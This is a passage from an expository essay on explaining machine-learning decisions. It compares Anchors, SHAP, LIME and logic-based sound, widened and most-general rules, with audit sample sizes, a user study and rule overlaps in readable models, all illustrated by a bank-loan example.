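Consistency and sufficiency can differ for the same rule. Dasgupta and colleagues ran Anchors on the Adult dataset with a low threshold of 0.5 and examined the rule it gave for a 38-year-old farm worker. Anchors gave the same rule to 2,364 people in the test data, and the model predicted a low income for all of them, so the rule's consistency was 1. But 7,438 people met the rule's conditions, and the model predicted a high income for 389 of them, so its sufficiency was 0.95. Anchors had given those 389 people other explanations.

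An explanation can be highly consistent and still be empty. A program that explained every approval with "A" and every declined application with "D" would be perfectly consistent. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent too, because its scores always add up to the output minus a constant, so anyone can recover the output from them. The disputed scores in the truth table pass this test because they add up to −3/16, and adding the average output of 3/16 gives the correct class, 0. The test does not check whether SHAP divided the total sensibly among the features.

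Sufficiency is more demanding, but it applies only if one can tell which other inputs an explanation covers. *DISCRET* (2024) uses both measures to assess explanations of estimated treatment effects, but reports sufficiency only for methods that produce rules.

Both measures are also hard to estimate when explanations rarely repeat. Dasgupta and colleagues compared ways of highlighting words to explain a linear model of film reviews. The estimated sufficiency was 0.71 for highlighting the word with the largest weight, 0.61 for Anchors, and 0.48 for always highlighting the first word. Highlighting every word scored 0, although its true sufficiency is 1, because no two reviews shared an explanation and such cases count as failures in the estimate. The figure for Anchors may therefore understate its precision. The ranking of methods can also change with the population. When the researchers divided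 the adult data into two groups with different shares of high earners, Anchors was the most consistent method in one group and SHAP in the other.

### What an outsider can check

Clive doesn't have the model, and he may not trust the bank. He and other customers could pool their decisions and explanations and check whether each customer's rule holds for the others. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many records such an audit needs.

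An auditor can treat an explanation as a region around the input together with a simple classifier for that region. For an anchor, the region contains the inputs that meet the rule's conditions, and the classifier always outputs the predicted class. The auditor chooses an acceptable error rate γ, such as 5%, and tries to estimate the share of explanations whose error rate within their own region exceeds γ. The key quantity is locality, λ, the probability that an input falls in the smallest region the method produces. For rules, this is the smallest coverage of any rule.

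The number of records needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that with many fewer records, any auditor has at least a one-in-three chance of a wrong estimate for some classifier and some set of explanations. Their proof uses explanations of the same form as anchors. They also describe an audit that succeeds with about

> 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

records, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Here ε₁ is the tolerance on γ, as a fraction of γ, and ε₂ is the tolerance on the estimated share of bad explanations.

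With γ at 5%, ε₁ at 0.5 and ε₂ at 0.05, the formula gives about 32,000 records if every rule covers at least 5% of customers. A large bank has that many customers, but a consumer group may struggle to collect their records. If the smallest rule covers one customer in a million, the formula gives 1.6 billion records.

Anchors suits an audit better than most methods because it looks for rules with wide coverage. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that its explanations can be auditable for tables with few features, but not for images, where almost no real picture meets a rule's conditions. They also prove a limit for explanations that fit a linear model within a ball around the input. For a simple dataset of three nested spheres in d dimensions, such an explanation of a point on the outer sphere either has an error rate of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. In 20 dimensions,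 that coverage is less than one input in a billion. They expect similar examples to exist for Anchors.

Sound rules are harder for outsiders to confirm because they usually cover fewer people, but a false claim of soundness is easier to refute than a false claim of high precision. If the bank calls Clive's rule sound, and Bessie meets its conditions but got her loan, the two of them have disproved the claim. If the bank claims only 95% precision, Bessie may be one of the permitted exceptions.

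Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that passing such an audit is necessary for trust but not sufficient, because a provider can mislead people with explanations that match the model. This is easy when a prediction has several minimal rules, because the provider can choose which one to show. Suppose that class 1 in the four-feature model means "declined" and x1 records gender. For the instance (0, 0, 1, 1), the bank can always show "x3 = 1 and x4 = 1" instead of "x1 = 0 and x4 = 1". The rule it shows is sound and minimal, so no customer's record will contradict it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider an auditor with access to the model the only way forward. Such an auditor could list the other explanations and find the one that includes gender.

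## What people can do with the rules

An auditor with access to the model can check a rule, but most people who receive one can only read it and act on it, so it matters whether the rule helps them do anything better. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether anchors help people with one task, predicting what a model will do with new inputs.

### The Anchors user study

The participants were 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. Two of the models used tabular data, one to predict income (the adult dataset) and the other to predict re-arrest (the recidivism dataset). For each of these models, students browsed ten predictions without explanations, then guessed the model's output for ten new people. They guessed for ten more people after seeing one explanation, and for another ten after seeing a second. Each student saw LIME explanations for one dataset and anchors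 for the other. Students were told to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

The other two tasks used a system that answers questions about pictures. For each picture, students guessed the system's answers to 20 questions before seeing explanations and to 20 afterwards. The explanations came from LIME for one picture and anchors for the other. They were similar in size, with at most five terms for LIME and one to five conditions for anchors.

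In the table, precision is the share of a student's confident answers that were right, and coverage is the share of questions the student answered.

| Task | Explanations seen | Precision | Coverage | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | none | 54.8% | 79.6% | 29.8 |
| Adult | one LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28.5 |
| Adult | one anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 13.0 |
| Adult | two LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 37.8 |
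| Adult | two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 10.5 |
| Recidivism | none | 83.1% | 63.5% | 35.7 |
| Recidivism | one LIME | 98.1% | 55.4% | 24.6 |
| Recidivism | one anchor | 97.8% | 24.6% | 14.4 |
| Recidivism | two LIME | 72.9% | 63.1% | 24.4 |
| Recidivism | two anchors | 95.8% | 45.4% | 19.2 |
| Picture 1 | none | 61.5% | 39.8% | 18.7 |
| Picture 1 | LIME | 57.5% | 71.5% | 8.6 |
| Picture 1 | anchors | 93.0% | 31.9% | 5.4 |
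| Picture 2 | none | 68.4% | 30.8% | 13.9 |
| Picture 2 | LIME | 76.3% | 54.2% | 11.1 |
| Picture 2 | anchors | 98.9% | 27.3% | 3.7 |

Students with anchors were faster in every comparison and, with one exception, at least 93% of their answers were right. With LIME, between 57.5% and 98.1% of answers were right, and for the first picture the share was lower than with no explanation.

However, students with anchors also answered far fewer questions. Multiplying precision by coverage gives a rough count of right answers. After one explanation on the adult data, students with LIME got about 61 of every 100 questions right and 28 wrong, while those with anchors got 43 right and none wrong. After two explanations, students with LIME got about 71 right and 8 wrong, and those with anchors got 54 right and 8 wrong, so LIME was better there. LIME led to more right answers in all six comparisons, and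 to more wrong ones in five. Anchors mostly helped students recognize when they didn't know the answer, which is very useful if a wrong guess does serious harm, but less so if failing to answer does too.

A simulation in the same paper supports the same conclusion. A simulated user who applied LIME only above a certain predicted probability could match the precision of anchors, and neither method then had consistently higher coverage. But choosing that cutoff required the test data, and the cutoffs ranged from 67% to 91%. A real user therefore cannot know when to trust LIME's scores, even though they contain useful information.

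Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors to LIME, and 24 expected to be more precise with anchors. The other two expected to do better with LIME but did better with anchors.

This is a small study. The coverage figures are consistent with about 13 students, and so 130 questions, for each type of explanation on each table, which means the 97.8% for one anchor on the recidivism data is based on about 32 answers. The students also knew what a model and a prediction are, which many bank customers don't. The test cases for the tables were random rows of real data, where a rare counterexample would almost never appear, so the study provides little evidence about the harm that rare exceptions can do.

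The students also didn't see any exact rules. The comparisons between Anchors and exact methods described earlier measured correctness, length and speed, not what people did with the rules. A sound rule can't mislead a student who applies it properly, but it usually covers fewer people, so students would probably have said "I don't know" even more often.

### How much longer sound rules are

When Ignatiev and colleagues checked anchors for boosted trees in 2019, they also recorded how many conditions each rule had. The table gives the averages.

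| Dataset (number of features) | Anchors | Minimal sound rule | Smallest sound rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending (9) | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Adult (12) | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Compas (11) | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Recidivism (15) | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| German (21) | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 |

The number of conditions added to make a rule sound ranges from almost none on the lending data to about seven on the German credit data. Subercaseaux and colleagues think a person can take in about nine conditions at most. Searching for the smallest rule lowered the German average to 6.3 conditions but took about 63 seconds per prediction, compared with eight seconds for a minimal rule.

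Some anchors are much longer than the average. The longest anchor on the german data had 21 conditions, one for every feature, while no minimal sound rule had more than 15. The longest anchors were also longer than the longest minimal sound rules on compas and recidivism. Giving up soundness therefore doesn't guarantee a short rule for a given prediction.

### Widening the conditions

The number of conditions isn't the only thing that limits a rule's use. An abductive explanation in its basic form fixes exact values, and a rule that begins "IF height = 1.825 m" covers almost nobody. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, point out that "between 1.75 m and 1.84 m" would be more informative. They start from an abductive explanation and widen each condition as far as the proof allows. An inflated explanation gives every feature i in the set S a set of allowed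 values Eᵢ, which includes the instance's own value, such that

> for every x in F: if xᵢ is in Eᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(x) = f(v).

None of the sets can grow any further without admitting a counterexample.

One example is a model that predicts course grades. The final score is either the weighted average 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework or the mark for an optional project, whichever is higher. All marks run from 0 to 10, and a score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. One student has 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project. The weighted average is also 8, so the grade is B.

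The rule "IF quiz = 5 AND project = 8 THEN B" is sound. The project keeps the score at 8 or above, and even perfect marks for the exam and homework would only bring the weighted sum to 8.5. To widen it, the program raises the quiz mark in steps of 0.2 and checks the worst case each time, with the exam and homework at 10. At 6.6 the sum is 8.98, still a B, but at 6.8 it is 9.04, an A. In the other direction the quiz mark can fall to 0, because the project secures the B by itself. The project mark can vary from 7 to 8.8 in the same way. The result is

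> IF quiz is at most 6.6 AND project is between 7 and 8.8 THEN B

If all marks are whole numbers and every combination is equally common, the original rule covers one student in 121, and the widened rule, which still has two conditions, covers 14 in 121.

Rules over unordered values can be widened in a similar way. Another of their models rates drivers as an accident risk if they are junior or senior (but not adult) and their car is red, blue, green or black. The rule for a junior driver with a red car covers one of the 18 combinations of age group and color. The widened rule covers all eight risky combinations, so here a single explanation describes the whole model.

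Many anchors already use ranges, but Alibi sets the limits of those ranges from percentiles of the data. Here the limits come from the model. For tree ensembles, these limits are exact because the prediction can change only at the trees' thresholds.

For other models, small steps make the search slow, while large ones can overshoot the limit. A step of 2 would take the quiz mark from 5 straight to 7, where the rule fails, so the upper limit would stay at 5. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) avoids steps by using an optimizer to find the limit directly, which for the quiz is just under 6.67.

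Izza and colleagues tried to widen explanations of 100-tree random forests on 38 datasets and succeeded to some extent on all but three. A yes/no condition can't be widened, because allowing both values would be the same as dropping it. Widening added an average of 149 values or intervals on the german data, but only 7 on adult and about 2 on lending and recidivism. It took about seven seconds on average, and 144 seconds on the slowest dataset. They didn't test whether people found the wider rules more useful.

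### Choosing the widest rule

Widening one condition in a rule can limit how far another can be widened. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose two credit scores, each from 0 to 10, add up to at least 10, and an applicant has 8 on both. If the program widens the condition on the first score as far as it can, the rule becomes "first score at least 2 and second at least 8". If it starts with the second score, the rule becomes "first score at least 8 and second at least 2". Each rule covers 16% of applicants if all scores are equally likely. The rule "both scores at least 5" is also sound and can't be widened further, but it covers 25%.

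Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025), in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, argue for the explanation that applies most broadly because it is "the one most likely to seem sensible". A bank that shows customers only one rule would presumably prefer that one. Ribeiro and colleagues also prefer rules with wide coverage, but they and the formal-methods researchers still disagree about which rules are acceptable.

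A wide rule can also cover people who are close to getting a different prediction. The widened grade rule covers a student with a score of 8.98, just short of an A. In an example from *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, one sound rule covers two irises, both classified as setosa. The model gives the first a 2% chance of being another species and the second a 49% chance. A botanist who read only the rule would trust both predictions equally.

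In experiments on boosted trees, ordinary sound rules often guaranteed much less confidence than the model had in its prediction for the explained instance. People can avoid this by requiring a minimum confidence for every input the rule covers. The deletion algorithm still works with this requirement, because adding a condition cannot lower the lowest confidence among the covered inputs. Raising the minimum made the rules only modestly longer.

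### Models made of readable rules

These methods try to explain models that people can't read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions we should stop explaining such models and use interpretable ones instead. If the bank's model were a short set of rules, Clive could read the rules the bank applied, and nobody would have to check whether a separate explanation matched the model.

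Ribeiro and colleagues agree that a user should be able to guess what such a model will do with any input, whereas an anchor covers only some inputs. But they say that these models are often not accurate enough, and that almost none suit text or images. The limitation on text and images matters less to a bank, whose data are tables.

The logic-based researchers object for a different reason, that readable models need explaining too. Marques-Silva examines a decision tree with five yes/no features, produced by an algorithm that learns optimal trees. One of its paths tests all five features, although x3 = 1 and x5 = 1 are enough to guarantee the prediction. Six of the tree's eight paths contain at least one unnecessary test. In some other trees, a path tests every feature when one would be enough.

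He concedes that unnecessary tests don't make an explanation incorrect and arguably do little harm in a small tree. But he answers that if unnecessary features were acceptable, listing every feature as the explanation would be too. I don't find this convincing, because a list of 50 features is useless, while using five tests where two would do is only a nuisance. His objection is stronger for large, deep trees, which he notes are also in use.

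Decision lists cause a worse problem, because the rule that applied may not be sufficient for the prediction. His example, which also produced the disputed claim about x2 discussed earlier, is this list:

1. IF x1 = 1 AND x3 = 1 THEN 1
2. ELSE IF x2 = 1 AND x4 = 1 AND x6 = 1 THEN 0
3. ELSE IF x1 = 0 AND x3 = 1 THEN 1
4. ELSE IF x4 = 1 AND x6 = 1 THEN 0
5. ELSE IF x1 = 0 AND x3 = 0 THEN 1
6. ELSE IF x6 = 1 THEN 0
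7. ELSE 1

For the input (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1), line 2 applies and gives class 0. A sound explanation has to rule out line 1, so it needs either x1 = 0 or x3 = 0. The values x2 = 1, x4 = 1 and x6 = 1, which a reader would naturally take as the reason, are not enough, because an input that also has x1 = 1 and x3 = 1 gets class 1 from line 1.

The choice determines whether the explanation needs the condition on x2. With x3 = 0, line 3 can't apply either, so an input with x2 = 0 would reach line 4 and still get class 0. The condition on x2 is then unnecessary, and the explanation is x3 = 0, x4 = 1 and x6 = 1. With x1 = 0, the condition on x2 has to stay, because an input with x2 = 0 and x3 = 1 would get class 1 from line 3. Neither explanation matches the line that applied, and the reader had to trace four lines to find them. Finding a minimal explanation is NP-hard for decision lists in general,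 so customers shouldn't be expected to do it in their heads.

### When a rule can be read off safely

Without an order, no earlier line can interfere, but two rules for different classes may apply to the same input. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* calls this negative overlap and illustrates it with rules that include these three:

- IF salary > 0 AND size ≠ 140 AND age > 10 AND color = blue AND weight > 80 THEN 1
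- IF salary > 0 AND size = 140 THEN 1
- IF size > 120 AND weight < 85 THEN 0

An adult with a salary, the color blue, size 130 and weight 82 meets the conditions of both the top and bottom rules. The model must break the tie somehow, so neither rule reliably describes what it will do.

The top rule also has unnecessary conditions. Only people aged 18 or over have a salary in this example, so "age > 10" adds nothing to "salary > 0". The condition "size ≠ 140" is unnecessary because, without it, the rule would also cover people of size 140 with a salary, and the middle rule already puts them in class 1.

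Rule-learning programs often produce such overlaps. In 115 rule sets learned with Orange, a popular data-mining program, about half of all pairs of rules for different classes overlapped on average. In 164 sets from a program called Boomer, 99% did. The analysis of another 28 sets ran out of time. Boomer adds up the votes of many overlapping rules on purpose, as boosted trees do, so any one rule explains little of the final decision. Explaining that decision requires a solver, and Ignatiev and Marques-Silva have adapted a MaxSAT method for tree ensembles to ensembles of rules, which have a simpler structure.

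By this measure, anchors seem to overlap fairly little. In the repeat of the original Anchors experiments, 0.25% to 9.4% of pairs of anchors for different classes overlapped, depending on the dataset and model. The objection that anchors can conflict therefore also applies to many supposedly readable rule sets.

Decision trees have no overlaps, because every input follows exactly one path, but they have many unnecessary conditions. Of 196 classification trees learned with scikit-learn, 175 had at least one condition that was unnecessary because other paths covered the same inputs. On average, a third of the conditions in those 175 trees were unnecessary in this way. The analysis of the other 21 trees timed out. Trees from a program that searches for optimal trees had fewer such conditions, about 10% on average in the trees that had any.

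These faults determine when a person can safely take an explanation directly from a model's rules. If a rule applies to an input and overlaps with no rule for another class, its conditions guarantee the prediction. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* adds that the explanation is also minimal if no rules for different classes overlap anywhere in the set and the rule has no unnecessary conditions.

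The claim about minimality needs one more requirement, because most rule sets have a default class for inputs that no rule covers. For example, the rules "IF a AND b THEN 1" and "IF NOT a THEN 0", with class 1 as the default, don't overlap. Under the paper's definition, b is necessary because no other rule covers inputs with a but not b. But those inputs get class 1 by default, so a alone guarantees class 1.

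A bank can test a rule set for overlaps before using it, with one solver query for each pair of rules. It can then change the rules that conflict, or warn customers not to rely on them. A decision tree doesn't need this test, because its paths never overlap and the default never applies. Clive could take his path through the tree as a sound rule without any software, and the bank would need a program only to shorten it.
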